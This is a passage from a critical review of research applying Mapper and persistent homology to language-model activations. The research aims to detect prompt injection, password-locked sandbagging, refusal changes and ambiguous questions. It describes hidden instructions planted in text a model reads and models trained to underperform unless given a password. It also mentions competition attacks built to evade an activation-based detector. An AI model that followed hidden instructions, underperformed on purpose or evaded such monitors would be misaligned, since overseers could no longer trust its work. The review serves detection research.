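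The largest improvement was on breast cancer data, where the radius rose from 0.0011 to 0.1596. But the paper also reports that changing *m* by 0.10 altered 11 edges of this graph. No edges can change within a radius of 0.1596, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

The graph has 100 nodes, 21 edges and 94 separate pieces. This is only possible if seven nodes are all connected to one another and the other 93 have no connections. The patients had just two diagnoses, benign and malignant.

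## What has Mapper found in language models so far?

Researchers have used Mapper to show that language models separate different uses of a word and group words by topic, and that some of their internal features fall into related families. No published study appears to have applied Mapper to sycophancy, refusal or deception, so the structure found so far is mostly linguistic or conceptual.

Most of these studies could not have found a behavioural mode. They examine BERT and its relatives, which are encoder models. An encoder reads a whole text in both directions and produces a vector for every token, but it does not hold conversations, so it has no user to flatter or evade. Each point in the cloud is one word in one sentence, pooled with words from thousands of other sentences. A node is therefore a group of word occurrences, not a group of responses. (These papers usually call the vectors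 embeddings.)

### Branches in BERT

In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) passed 4,780 sentences through the 12-layer BERT-base and built graphs from the activations of the 81,857 tokens. Their filter was the length of the activation vector, and their usual cover had 80 intervals with 30% overlap. They clustered each slice with DBSCAN, which starts a cluster wherever a point has enough others within a given radius. The user sets the radius and the minimum number of points. DBSCAN treats isolated points as outliers, which get no node in the graph.

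In the last layer, a chain of nodes containing both "me" and "my" split into a branch for each word. The "my" branch also included a dialect sentence, "I was riding on me bike", which suggests grammatical role mattered as well as spelling. In layer 9, one fork separated "in" used for times from "in" used for places, and other branches separated water in the sea from water in recipes.

A specialist in language processing interpreted these branches by reading the sentences, without a statistical test. For an image-recognition network, Rathore and colleagues checked one branch. They projected its activations and about 86,000 neighbouring activations onto two principal components, and the branch appeared separate from the rest. This is weak support, because Mapper had already selected those activations because they formed dense clusters.

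The settings also varied between the BERT examples. One used cosine distance, another 40% overlap and a third 100 intervals. Rathore and colleagues acknowledge that users may adjust the settings until the graph matches their expectations.

### What fine-tuning does to the graph

*TopoBERT* (Rathore, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tracked BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and the much smaller BERT-Tiny during fine-tuning. The main task was to classify prepositions by meaning. The filter was again vector length, with 50 intervals and 50% overlap by default.

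The paper measures how mixed a node's labels are by its purity, defined as 1 minus the ratio of the labels' entropy to the highest possible entropy. With four labels, a node split evenly between two of them has a purity of 0.5. Before fine-tuning, the graph of BERT-base's last layer had one large chain of mostly mixed nodes, plus some isolated nodes. Afterwards, it had separate chains, most of them dominated by one label. Layer 1 barely changed. Fine-tuning rewards a model for separating the labels, so the graphs mainly confirm an expected effect and show which layers fine-tuning changes.

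At layer 9, average purity had a correlation of 0.930 with accuracy on unseen examples across fine-tuning checkpoints. But both quantities rose quickly and then levelled off, and any two quantities that do this will be correlated. In a more informative test, Rathore and colleagues found the training example nearest to each unseen example and used the purity of its node to predict whether the model would classify the unseen example correctly. The model classified nearly 80% of all the examples correctly, and a higher share of those it was predicted to get right. The predictions missed some of the examples that the model classified correctly.

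One result comes close to discovering an unlabelled group. In RoBERTa, a chain of examples with the same label separated "as" at the start of a sentence from "as" later on, a distinction the labels did not include. But RoBERTa distinguishes capital letters, so "As" and "as" can enter the model as different tokens. The graph may simply reflect a difference in spelling that coincides with a difference in grammar.

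*When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2025) uses Mapper to explore a harder classification problem, ambiguous texts on which human annotators disagree.

### Explainable Mapper

Interpreting a graph by hand means reading hundreds or thousands of sentences. *Explainable Mapper* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) uses GPT-4o for much of this work. Its "explanation agent" is a set of prompts, not an autonomous system. For a single node, GPT-4o receives the node's words and sentences and describes their common usage in 50 words or fewer. With other prompts, it compares two nodes or describes how usage changes along a path.

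The first case study repeats TopoBERT's set-up, with a BERT-base model fine-tuned on 4,282 prepositions and vector length as the filter. In layer 1, the nodes mixed uses of "since" meaning "from that time" with uses meaning "because". By layer 6, the two meanings lay towards opposite ends of a path, and by layer 12 the word had split into three separate components. The final split is unsurprising because the fine-tuning labels distinguish these meanings, but the graphs show how it develops across layers.

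The number of groups Mapper finds depends on the cover. In the supplement to *Explainable Mapper*, three kinds of preposition in the last layer share one component when the cover has 20 intervals. With 50 intervals, one kind separates from the other two, and with 80 all three are almost fully separate.

The second case study compares BERT-base with ModernBERT, a newer encoder, on 27,504 words from the CIA World Factbook. The cover has 50 intervals with 30% overlap, adjusted to the density of the data. In the last layer of both models, "government" split into one component about public finances and another about politics. ModernBERT also had a component for the world's five oceans. These groups appeared without fine-tuning on labels, but they reflect the subject matter of the Factbook.

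The clustering settings would make it hard to find a rare mode this way. Yan and colleagues set DBSCAN's radius to the median distance from a word to its fifth-nearest neighbour. About half the words have at least five neighbours within that radius, and fewer do when DBSCAN counts only neighbours in the same slice. A word with too few neighbours appears in the graph only if it lies close to a denser group. A small, scattered set of evasive answers could be missing from the graph entirely.

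The graphs are also highly fragmented. According to the supplement, BERT-base's Factbook graphs averaged 823 nodes and 487 separate components per layer. At least 151 of those components must be single nodes, because with fewer the total would exceed 823 nodes. As the previous section explained, the settings alone can produce disconnected components. A researcher who treated each one as a candidate mode would have hundreds to investigate per layer.

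### What the verification agent can confirm

GPT-4o may describe a node incorrectly, so Yan and colleagues add a "verification agent". GPT-4o writes five variations of every sentence in the node, keeping the word under study but replacing one other word or rephrasing the sentence. The software recomputes the word's activation and keeps a variation only if the activation stays close to the node's other members. GPT-4o then describes the remaining variations using the original prompt. A small language model turns the original and new descriptions into vectors, and the cosine similarity between them is the consistency score.

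A low score is a useful warning, because it means minor changes in wording produced a different description. A high score shows only that the description is stable, as Yan and colleagues stress. A wrong or uninformative description can still score well for two reasons. First, the procedure discards variations that leave the node, which are the cases most likely to reveal what its members have in common. Second, the prompt for a single node includes no sentences from outside it. For example, "Words in an economic context" could describe many nodes in a graph of the Factbook, and GPT-4o would probably give much the same description after a few words had changed.

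In the supplement, a comparison between two components received a consistency score of 0.92. GPT-4o had associated one component with "abundance or lack" of resources and the other with "scarcity". The expert using the tool objected that lack and scarcity are nearly the same, and called the high score potentially misleading. The expert's own theory, that one component was about island countries and the other about mainland ones, also failed, because a second reading showed island countries in both.

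This was one of 26 cases in a study with six researchers, none of whom had used Mapper before. They confirmed GPT-4o's explanation in 19 cases and rejected it in three. According to the supplement's table of cases, they confirmed it in 4 of the 7 cases where they had already formed a specific hypothesis from the data, and in 15 of the 19 where they had only a general idea or none. The numbers are small, but they fit the concern that people accept a plausible explanation more easily when they have nothing to compare it with.

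Users can also refute an explanation with the tool's trajectory feature. GPT-4o turns a sentence from one node into a sentence from another in small steps, ideally one word at a time, and the software places each intermediate sentence on the graph. In a trajectory for "about", the word moved to a new component when "20 minutes" became "the car repair", and again when "some thoughts" became "doubts".

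In the original July 2025 version of *Explainable Mapper*, GPT-4o suggested that precise times distinguished two groups of sentences containing "until". A trajectory contradicted this, because two sentences with precise times fell in the wrong group. The change of group coincided with "until" moving towards the end of the sentence. In a trajectory for "until" in the later supplement, the change coincided with the words "have to". Neither result establishes why the groups are separate, because each trajectory is one of many possible routes and some steps change several words.

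Yan and colleagues leave models such as Llama and GPT to future work. In these models, later words don't affect a token's activation, so the variations would need a different design. To study evasion, a researcher could vary the wording of a question and record the activation at its last token, to see whether small changes move the activation from one group to another.

### From activations to features

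Some researchers doubt that raw activations are the right data points for Mapper. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Carlsson and colleagues at BluelightAI, states that applying these methods directly to a large language model's weights or activations "yields limited insights". Carlsson co-invented Mapper, and BluelightAI sells Cobalt, software based on a variant of it, so the company has a commercial interest in the results.

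The post recommends first training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a type of phrase. The features then become the points of the cloud, and a node is a group of similar features. Nodes are easier to name this way, but they no longer contain prompts or responses, so a researcher looking for a behavioural mode would still have to check which responses activate the features in a node.

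The post uses examples to argue for building graphs from features, but does not compare these graphs with graphs of raw activations. The main example uses cosine similarity to compare features that OpenAI extracted from GPT-2-small. One sequence of three nodes runs from phrases such as "attributed to" and "associated with", through verbs such as "connect" and "belong", to phrases such as "according to" and "in conjunction with". Carlsson and colleagues interpret this as a progression towards more explicit relationships. A simpler reading is that the phrases end in "to" or "with", and that the verbs are often followed by one of these words. The post does not test which reading is better.

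Below the post, a comment introducing a notebook for similar graphs describes a more promising find. The graph had grouped many features that respond to the previous token, which drew attention to a function that the automatically generated explanations had mostly missed. The commenter suggested that the features might belong to a single attention head but had not yet checked.

BluelightAI has since applied Cobalt to two small Qwen3 models, which do generate text. It extracted more than 573,000 features using cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and imitate a model's computation from layer to layer. The graphs connect features that tend to be active together. An analyst picks a cluster of two to five features from a graph, and the software searches earlier layers for the features with the strongest positive connections to that cluster.

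In one example, the cluster responds to software exceptions (error conditions in a program). The search led back to features for "problems" that need fixing, then for checking results, and then for mild and severe medical conditions. BluelightAI presents this as the development of a concept through the network. But the graph contributed only the starting cluster, and the rest came from the model's connection weights. BluelightAI does not report an experiment that switches off the medical features to see whether the exception features weaken. With so many features to choose from, an analyst can find a plausible story by chance.

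*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that starts from a list of concepts instead of the whole set of features. It covers about 65,000 features from each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b, an open Google model. The user loads a list, such as 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, and the tool finds features whose automatically generated explanations resemble those concepts. It then connects these features with Ball Mapper. By default it shrinks the balls until none contains more than five features, so the small size of the nodes results from this setting.

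Features for food and for electronic devices were mixed in the early layers and more clearly separated in the deeper ones. One node on the border between food and animals contained features for sugar, honey and bees. One path led from mathematics to computer science. Yan, Liu and colleagues present these as illustrations and do not measure how often such patterns would arise by chance.

They also warn that the results depend on the quality of the automatic explanations, a serious limitation given the misinterpreted features in GPT-2-small. A researcher studying sycophancy could load concepts such as flattery and agreement. The tool would show how features with matching explanations relate to one another, but it would miss any feature involved in sycophancy whose explanation described something else.

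## Do persistence diagrams change when a model's behaviour changes?

Persistence diagrams change when a prompt contains a hidden instruction, when a password unlocks abilities a model has learned to suppress, and during fine-tuning. In most of these experiments, however, the researchers grouped activations by the model's input rather than its behaviour, so a change in the diagram may reflect only a change in input.

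### Six models and a hidden instruction

The largest study, by Fay and colleagues, was an oral presentation at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. It covers six instruction-tuned models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters: two Phi-3 models from Microsoft, Mistral 7B, Mixtral-8x7B, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3. The activations come from a dataset that *Get my drift?* (2024) introduced for detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the model will read, such as a web page, hoping the model will follow it.

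Each input in the dataset combines a user's request with a block of text. Clean inputs have ordinary text, while manipulated inputs have an extra instruction somewhere in the text, often a harmful one. Every input ends by asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. The dataset records the activation at the last token of the input, before the model has listed or carried out any requests.

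Fay and colleagues tested five layers of each model, usually 1, 8, 16, 24 and 32, using the batches described earlier (64 per condition, each of 4,096 activations). They summarised each batch's diagram with 41 numbers. Of these, 35 are seven statistics (the mean, minimum, maximum, standard deviation and three quartiles) for each of five quantities: H0 deaths, and the births, deaths, lifetimes and birth-to-death ratios of H1 loops. The other six are the number of bars, the total persistence and the entropy for H0 and for H1.

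Dropping near-duplicates left between four and nine of these numbers at each layer of Mistral 7B, including the number of H0 bars, which was uninformative. The classifier, a logistic regression trained on 70% of the batches, labelled all the others correctly at every layer tested in all six models. It relied mainly on the mean H0 death and the number of loops.

### How much of the signature is shape?

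Manipulated activations lie further apart, and their cloud has fewer loops, which form later and last longer. Fay and colleagues call this difference topological compression. Spacing alone could explain much of it, because a wider cloud of the same shape would also have loops that form later and last longer. In the last layer of Mistral 7B, loops in the manipulated cloud formed 14.7 units later on average and disappeared 15.1 units later, so they lasted only about 0.3 units longer.

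Stretching a cloud cannot change its number of loops, so the loop count is better evidence of a change in shape. In the same layer of Mistral 7B, the manipulated cloud had on average 166 fewer loops than the clean one, and in the last layer of Llama 3 8B it had 192 fewer. The H1 entropy, which stretching doesn't affect either, was also usually lower. But entropy tends to rise with the number of loops. The cloud with more loops had higher entropy in all 15 combinations of three models and five layers that the paper tabulates, so entropy may add little information beyond the loop count.

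The loop count is also the least consistent part of the signature. The mean H0 death was higher for manipulated inputs in all six models, and loop lifetimes had one exception, the last layer of Mixtral. The loop count had no consistent direction in Llama 3 70B, and in the last layer of Phi-3-mini the manipulated cloud had 136 more loops instead of fewer. A classifier restricted to loop counts, entropies and birth-to-death ratios would show how well the two conditions can be separated without information about spacing.

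### Batches and single activations

Fay and colleagues conclude that their classifier generally does better than linear methods, especially in early layers. At layer 1 of Mistral 7B, it scored 100%. Linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two groups relative to their spread, scored 99.5%. A linear support vector machine scored 89%, and a logistic regression scored 87%. From layer 8 onward, linear discriminant analysis also reached 100%.

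But the topological classifier labelled about 38 held-out batches, while the linear methods labelled 600 single activations, so the 99.5% accuracy means three errors in 600.

Labelling a batch is much easier than labelling a single activation. Suppose some property of the activations differs between the conditions by a tenth of a standard deviation. A classifier using that property would label a single activation correctly about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Averaging the property over 4,096 independent activations would make the noise 64 times smaller, and the classifier would then label the batch correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

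Linear methods would also be more accurate on batches than on single activations. The weakest one in the comparison, a logistic regression on activations compressed to 128 numbers, labelled 62% of single activations correctly at layer 8. If it labelled each of the 4,096 activations in a batch and the batch took the majority label, about 2,550 of the labels would be correct, give or take 31, and a majority requires only 2,049. As long as the regression beats chance in both conditions, this method would almost never mislabel a batch. The results are therefore not evidence that persistent homology detects manipulated inputs better than a linear probe does.

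The batches also overlap heavily. If half of the roughly 62,000 activations are clean, about 99.8% of the activations in a held-out clean batch also appeared in at least one training batch. Malhotra and colleagues, whose study shares an author with this one, warn that treating overlapping samples as independent produces "highly inflated significance levels".

A further experiment by Fay and colleagues partly answers this objection. At layers 16 and 32 of Mistral 7B, 30 batches of only 100 activations per condition were enough for perfect classification. If the activations came from the full test set, fewer than one in ten would have appeared in both the training and the held-out batches. Batches of 100 reduce the noise only tenfold, so the difference between the conditions must be fairly large. Layer 1 needed at least 500 batches. The evidence is therefore strong for the later layers, where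 linear discriminant analysis already classified perfectly, and weaker for layer 1.

Both kinds of classifier were trained and tested on examples from the same pool, so neither was tested on unfamiliar data. *Get my drift?* used a harder test, training linear probes on some sources of text and instructions and testing them on others. The probes used the change in activation caused by reading the text block. Their score was the probability that they ranked a random manipulated input above a random clean one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Across the six models, scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.83 in the first layer, but every model reached at least 0.994 at its best layer.

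For the smaller Phi-3 model, the first-layer score fell from 0.98 on familiar kinds of input to 0.72 on unfamiliar ones. Early layers may therefore reflect the particular wording of the data more than manipulation in general. The topological classifier needs a similar test before anyone can conclude that it has an advantage in early layers.

### The case for interpretation

Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes separate the two conditions well. They describe their method as complementary, intended to explain how the geometry differs rather than to outperform probes at classification. This defence is reasonable, because a probe can provide a direction that separates two clouds of activations without revealing whether one is wider, denser or more fragmented.

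But the activations may be more spread out simply because the inputs are more varied. Manipulated inputs contain everything that clean inputs contain, plus an instruction that varies from one input to the next. Suppose the instruction adds independent variation to the activations, with half the variance already present. Squared distances would then grow by 50% and distances by about 22%, even if the model handled every instruction in the same way.

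The closing question makes this explanation more plausible, because a model about to list the requests in a text has more to represent when the text contains an extra one. The dataset also includes clean inputs in which the user makes two requests. If the cloud for these inputs is also wider and has fewer loops, the signature probably reflects the number of tasks rather than manipulation. Length could also be the cause, since the extra instruction makes an input longer.

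A simpler measure of spread gives similar results. In an appendix, Fay and colleagues compute the average cosine distance between the activation changes caused by the text block. This average was usually higher for manipulated inputs in deeper layers, although it was lower in the middle layers of Llama 3 70B. Much of the geometry can therefore be described without persistent homology. The main exception is the loop count, and the paper does not try to interpret individual loops.

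The appendices also include a test on attacks from a public competition, some of which participants had designed to evade an activation-based detector. At layer 16 of Mistral 7B, the attack cloud had 4 loops and the clean cloud had 12. Fay and colleagues take this as evidence that the signature persists under such attacks. But the attack cloud had 50 H0 bars and the clean cloud had 64, so the attack cloud contained fewer points, and smaller clouds usually have fewer loops. The clean messages were also written by a language model, so they could differ from the attacks in style.

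In this test, the mean H0 death was lower for the attacks, at 51.7 compared with 55.4, although the median was slightly higher. Fay and colleagues attribute the lower mean to a few attack activations that lay very close together. This is plausible, but the mean H0 death was the leading feature in the main experiment, and here it would have suggested that the attacks were clean.

### Obeying, refusing and ignoring

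A manipulated input does not always change what the model does, so Fay and colleagues sorted the manipulated inputs into three groups, according to whether the model executed the hidden instruction, refused it or ignored it. This is the closest they come to comparing behaviours in their study of prompt injection, but they compared the groups using a measure of local variance instead of persistent homology.

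The measure starts from the change in activation that the text block causes. For each input, it takes the 30 nearest neighbours of that change and finds the direction in which they vary most. The local dispersion ratio is the total variance in all the other directions divided by the variance in that one. If the variances were 4, 3, 2 and 1, the ratio would be (3 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1.5. A high ratio means the neighbours spread out in many directions, and a low ratio means they lie mostly along one line.

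In the early layers, clean inputs had the highest ratios. In the middle layers of a Llama 3 model, the ratios were higher for executed and ignored instructions than for clean inputs, and lower for refused ones. Fay and colleagues suggest that the model uses extra capacity for instructions it elaborates and maps refused ones to a more compressed region.

That explanation fits poorly with the ignored instructions, because obeyed and ignored instructions both had high ratios even though the behaviours are opposites. The low ratio for refusals may also reflect the content of the requests. Models mostly refuse harmful requests, and a set of similar requests would vary less than a mixed set however the model responded. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing cases in which the model refused and obeyed the same request.

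Fay and colleagues tried several values for the number of neighbours and picked the one that gave the largest difference between clean and manipulated inputs, which favours a positive result. As a control, they divided a mixed pool of inputs at random into two balanced groups. They found systematic differences between the groups and interpret these as support for the measure. But two random halves of the same pool should not differ systematically, so this result needs an explanation.

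Other work suggests that the difference between clean and manipulated inputs is a poor guide to whether the model obeys a hidden instruction. *Get my drift?* trained a second network to place activations close together when the model had only the user's task and further apart when the text also contained another task. These distances were similar whether or not the model had carried out the hidden instruction. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found that the causes of compliance are concentrated in the final third of the network. A topological difference that appears by layer 8 of 32 is therefore more likely to mean that the model has read an extra instruction than that it will follow it.

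### From one layer to the next

Fay and colleagues also computed a persistence diagram for each input's neuron cloud, which plots each neuron's value at one layer against its value at the next. Most neurons change little between layers, so their points cluster around a diagonal line, but the points for neurons that change more can form loops away from it. The study used 1,000 clean and 1,000 manipulated inputs.

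In the early layers of Mistral 7B, the loops had a greater total length for clean inputs than for manipulated ones. This reversed from about layer 12 in Mistral and around layer 15 in Llama 3 8B, but in the smaller Phi-3 model the total length remained greater for clean inputs in the unscaled data. The difference disappeared when Fay and colleagues shuffled the neurons so that values from different neurons were paired, and it largely disappeared for layers ten apart. The effect therefore depends on how individual neurons change over short stretches of the network.

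Fay and colleagues pooled all the inputs and measured how much the total loop length varied at each layer. Layers with more variation tended to have larger differences between clean and manipulated inputs, with rank correlations of 0.78 for Mistral 7B, 0.93 for Llama 3 8B and 0.50 for Phi-3. The researchers propose using this variation to find informative layers when no labels are available.

Part of this correlation is automatic. When two groups of equal size have means that differ by *d*, the difference adds *d*²/4 to the variance of the pooled data, so a layer with a large difference tends to have a large variance. In a realistic log, manipulated inputs might be only 0.5% of the total. The difference would then add about 0.005*d*², 50 times less, and variation caused by topic or length could easily hide it. Even when the method works, it identifies only a layer, and the researcher still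 has to find the manipulated inputs.

### Two models trained to underperform

The sandbagging experiment is closer to a test of behaviour. Fay and colleagues used 3,347 synthetic questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, after removing any that the original models could not answer. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on each question twice, once with a password and the correct answer, and once without the password and with a wrong answer. They call the models "locked" when the password is absent.

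The same kind of classifier again separated the two conditions perfectly. According to the paper, prompt injection and sandbagging share a consistent signature, but the results in the appendix are more mixed. The table shows how much later, on average, loops formed in the manipulated cloud than in the clean one, and in the locked cloud than in the unlocked one. If the signature were consistent, every number would be positive.

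| Layer | Llama 3 8B, injection | Llama 3 8B, locked | Mistral 7B, injection | Mistral 7B, locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.0005 | +0.013 | −0.0004 | +0.005 |
| 8 | +0.06 | +0.34 | +0.03 | +0.19 |
| 16 | +0.32 | +0.05 | +0.24 | −0.04 |
| 24 | +0.99 | +0.12 | +0.57 | −0.67 |
| 32 | +18.34 | +0.98 | +14.74 | −14.65 |

Llama 3 8B mostly fits the pattern. Its locked state had fewer loops, which formed later at every layer and lasted longer at every layer except 16. In Mistral 7B, the shift in births and deaths reversed from layer 16 onward, and by the last layer it was about as large as the effect of prompt injection in the other direction. Locked Mistral had fewer loops at four of the five layers, but only by 9 to 27, and the numbers were almost equal at layer 24.

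The mean H0 death fits even less well. For prompt injection, a high value led the classifier to predict "manipulated". For Mistral 7B, a low value led it to predict "locked" at every layer except the first. The same was true of Llama 3 8B at layers 8 and 16, but the pattern was less clear in later layers. These observations describe how the classifier used the feature alongside others, not the feature's raw averages. Still, a detector that had learned the injection signature could not safely use it to recognise underperformance.

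The password also complicates the comparison because it appears in every unlocked prompt and no locked prompt, so the clouds differ in input as well as behaviour. A better control would be an incorrect password of similar length, which should leave the model locked. If the cloud for incorrect passwords resembled the ordinary locked cloud, the difference between the locked and unlocked clouds would be more likely to reflect underperformance.

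Reused activations may also be a bigger problem here. The diagrams come from questions held out of the fine-tuning. If those questions were among the 3,347, there were too few to fill a batch of 4,096, so the batches must have been smaller or contained repeated activations.

### Opposite changes under one name

*The Shape of Vulnerability* (Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) also reports topological compression, but in attention maps. This workshop paper covers six small models, including BERT, RoBERTa and DistilGPT2, and focuses on the middle layers. The points are the tokens of one prompt, and two tokens are close if the attention between them is strong. The sandbagging test used 50 restaurant and business reviews, with and without a prefix meant to discourage good performance. The code injection test used 20 programming tasks, with and without a malicious prefix.

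With the sandbagging prefixes, loops formed earlier and had shorter lifetimes, and more of them existed at once. Fay and colleagues usually found the opposite for prompt injection. Both studies use the term "compression", but Tsai and colleagues define it as shorter lifetimes, tighter clustering of loops in the persistence diagram and an earlier peak in the number of loops. The studies therefore do not confirm each other, but they do not contradict each other either, because one analysed a cloud of tokens linked by attention and the other a cloud of activations from many prompts.

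The prefixes also make the inputs longer, which could explain much of the result. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so their average falls as the input grows, from 1/77 (0.013) for an input of 77 tokens to 1/91 (0.011) if a prefix adds 14 more. The number of loops peaked at about the same values, 0.013 without the prefixes and 0.011 with them. More tokens also give more opportunities for loops.

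This explanation assumes that the distances were the attention weights. The paper's formula instead uses 1 minus the attention, but that is hard to reconcile with the paper's results. For a loop to form at a distance of 0.01, each of its tokens would need a rescaled attention score of about 0.99 with at least two others, which could rarely happen. If the weights did serve as distances, the analysis joined the most weakly connected tokens first, and the loops would mean something quite different. Testing harmless prefixes of the same length would show whether the content of the prefix matters.

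Tsai and colleagues also measured the bottleneck distance between diagrams with and without the prefixes. For BERT, it averaged 0.0035 for sandbagging and 0.0048 for code injection. CodeBERT, a model trained on programming languages, had the largest distance for code injection, 0.0092. They interpret this as a sign of vulnerability, but a larger change in attention doesn't establish that an attack works better.

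None of this shows a change in behaviour. Five of the six models are encoders, which do not write answers, and the sixth, DistilGPT2, was not trained to follow instructions. The paper's examples of degraded output are illustrations, not responses from the models. The models could not have decided to underperform, so the experiment tests only how a prefix about underperforming affects their attention.

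### Shape and refusal during fine-tuning

Malhotra and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and changed the model, so they did not have to compare different inputs. They fine-tuned TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B on human-preferred answers from a public Anthropic dataset, training one version of each model to be helpful, one to be harmless, and one to be both. Phi-3-mini already had instruction training, and the others were base models.

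Malhotra and colleagues computed diagrams at regular checkpoints for their three sets of 250 prompts. They measured the speed of topological change as the Wasserstein distance between the H1 diagrams of consecutive checkpoints. In every model, the speed rose to an early peak and then fell. It peaked between steps 15 and 20 of 300 in Gemma, and between steps 5 and 10 of 400 in Phi-3-mini and Mistral.

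To check this pattern, they shuffled the order of the checkpoints many times and recalculated how much of the change fell in the first third of the period. The real order showed significantly more early change than the shuffled orders in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training goal. New runs with different random seeds produced the same burst in the three base models. The burst is therefore one of the more reliable findings in this area.

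Persistent homology may not have been necessary to find this burst, because the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and its mean pairwise distance all showed it too. In Gemma and Phi-3-mini, these measures soon returned to their baselines while the H1 distance stayed higher. Malhotra and colleagues take this as evidence that topology captures something the other measures miss.

But all three simpler measures are averages over the cloud, so movements in different directions can cancel out. A Wasserstein distance adds up many small changes in individual loops, which do not cancel, so it will stay above zero as long as training keeps moving the activations slightly. A fairer comparison would use the average distance each activation moves between checkpoints.

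The evidence that the three training goals leave different signatures is weaker. At the end of training, some H1 statistics differed between goals by one to two standard deviations in Gemma, where the separation was clearest. However, the main comparison had only one run per goal, so the differences could be chance variation between runs, and Malhotra and colleagues point out that a permutation test is impossible. They also report that a multivariate distance between the goals was always positive, but such a distance cannot be negative.

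For the three base models, they ran three seeds per goal and found no difference between the goals during the early burst. The *p*-values were between 0.92 and 0.998, so randomly reassigning the runs to goals nearly always produced at least as much separation. These additional runs covered only the early period, so the differences at the end of training still need replication. All three goals changed the summary statistics in much the same direction, and harmless training generally changed them most.

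H0 entropy fell during fine-tuning in the three base models and rose in Phi-3-mini. Malhotra and colleagues attribute the difference to Phi-3-mini's starting point, but it was the only instruction-tuned model, so they can't rule out its other differences from the rest. The entropy also had little room to rise. They computed it from samples of 160 activations, which have 159 finite H0 bars, so the maximum is ln 159, or about 5.07. Random points from a Gaussian distribution gave about that value, and the fine-tuned models came close. When entropy is near its maximum, all the bars have nearly equal lengths, and no gap between groups stands out.

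Refusal of harmful prompts is the most relevant of the behaviours that Malhotra and colleagues tracked. In the base models, refusal rates stayed near 2–3% while the persistence diagrams changed. These rates represent only one or two refusals out of 60 prompts, so the measurement could easily miss a small but real increase. In Phi-3-mini, refusal rates ranged from 8% to 40% depending on the checkpoint and training goal. Its diagrams changed too, but so did those of the models whose refusal rates hardly moved, so a change in shape is not a reliable sign of a change in refusal.

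Refusal is a coarse measure, so Malhotra and colleagues also tracked the probabilities the models assigned to possible next tokens. Across three models and three goals, the topological peak came one checkpoint before the output peak in five of the nine cases and at the same checkpoint in the other four. Checkpoints were five training steps apart, so a gap of one checkpoint was the smallest difference the experiment could detect. The diagrams and the outputs changed at nearly the same time, as one would expect when the same training steps alter both.

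## Can topology identify the mode of a single response, and change it?

A persistence diagram of thousands of prompts describes the whole cloud of activations, so it cannot show whether a single answer is evasive. Each response is one point. Adding a point to a cloud of 4,096 activations adds one finite H0 bar to the existing 4,095, and the diagram does not record which points produced which bar. This is why Fay and colleagues' classifier labels batches.

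To identify the mode of a single response using topology, a researcher needs many points from the same prompt, such as its tokens, the attention heads that process it, or the steps of the model's written reasoning. Researchers have used these sets of points to look for ambiguous questions, hallucinations and good reasoning, but not for sycophancy or sandbagging. Others have used topology to steer or train models, but the gains are mostly small or hard to attribute to topology.

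### Seven numbers for one question

*TIPS* presents a method for detecting ill-posed questions, which are ambiguous, leave out necessary details or contain conflicting conditions. The point cloud is the activations of a question's tokens at one layer, compressed with PCA. Seven numbers summarise its persistence diagram. Three describe H0: the mean bar length, the entropy, and the share of the total length that belongs to the five longest bars. The other four are the loops' total and maximum persistence relative to the width of the cloud, their entropy, and whether there are any loops. A logistic regression classifies the question from these numbers.

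The paper tests eight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on two datasets. AmbigQA contains 11,842 questions in pairs of one ambiguous and one clear question. CLAMBER has nine classes, one for well-posed questions and eight for different problems a question can have. Scores are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and counts every class equally. On AmbigQA, the topological classifier averaged 78.6%, compared with 75.5% for a classifier that uses the values of seven selected neurons and 54.1% for the best prompting method. On CLAMBER, the three scores were 39.4%, 36.6% and 35.8%. The neuron classifier did better than the topological one on AmbigQA in three of the eight models, by up to 5.7 points.

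Question length could explain much of the AmbigQA result. One of the ambiguous questions asks who narrates "the hitchhiker guide to the galaxy". A clear version has to specify which film, radio series or recording, so it will usually be longer. Several of the seven numbers depend on length. If all the H0 bars were equally long, the five longest would make up 56% of the total bar length for a question of 10 tokens and 36% for one of 15. The mean bar length also tends to fall as points are added.

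The scores fit this explanation, since they varied by only 1.3 points across the eight models, while those of the neuron classifier varied by 17. A property of the text would produce such uniform scores, because every model reads the same questions. Including loops, which might have captured something subtler, did not improve the score on AmbigQA, where the three H0 numbers alone also scored 78.6%. *TIPS* does not report a classifier that uses only the number of tokens, so the size of the length effect is unknown.

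On CLAMBER, adding the loops raised the average from 36.5% to 39.4%, with a gain in every model. But the classifier did best on questions that come with conflicting worked examples, which it recognised every time in all eight models. These prompts are probably much longer than the others. The classifier recognised only 27% to 33% of the well-posed questions.

The paper also proves that, under strong assumptions, two of the seven numbers can separate clear questions from ambiguous ones. The proof assumes that an ambiguous question's tokens mirror its possible answers, for example by forming two groups with a gap between them. That gap produces one long H0 bar, but if questions have up to 21 tokens, the mean H0 bar averages it with as many as 19 others. The theorem therefore applies only if the gap is more than 20 times as wide as the widest one in any clear question. The experiments give no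 evidence that real questions meet these assumptions.

Even a perfect detector of ambiguity would not identify a behavioural mode, because a model can respond to the same ambiguous question by guessing or by asking what the user means. *TIPS* computes its seven numbers before the answer begins, so before the model has done either.

### Attention heads as points

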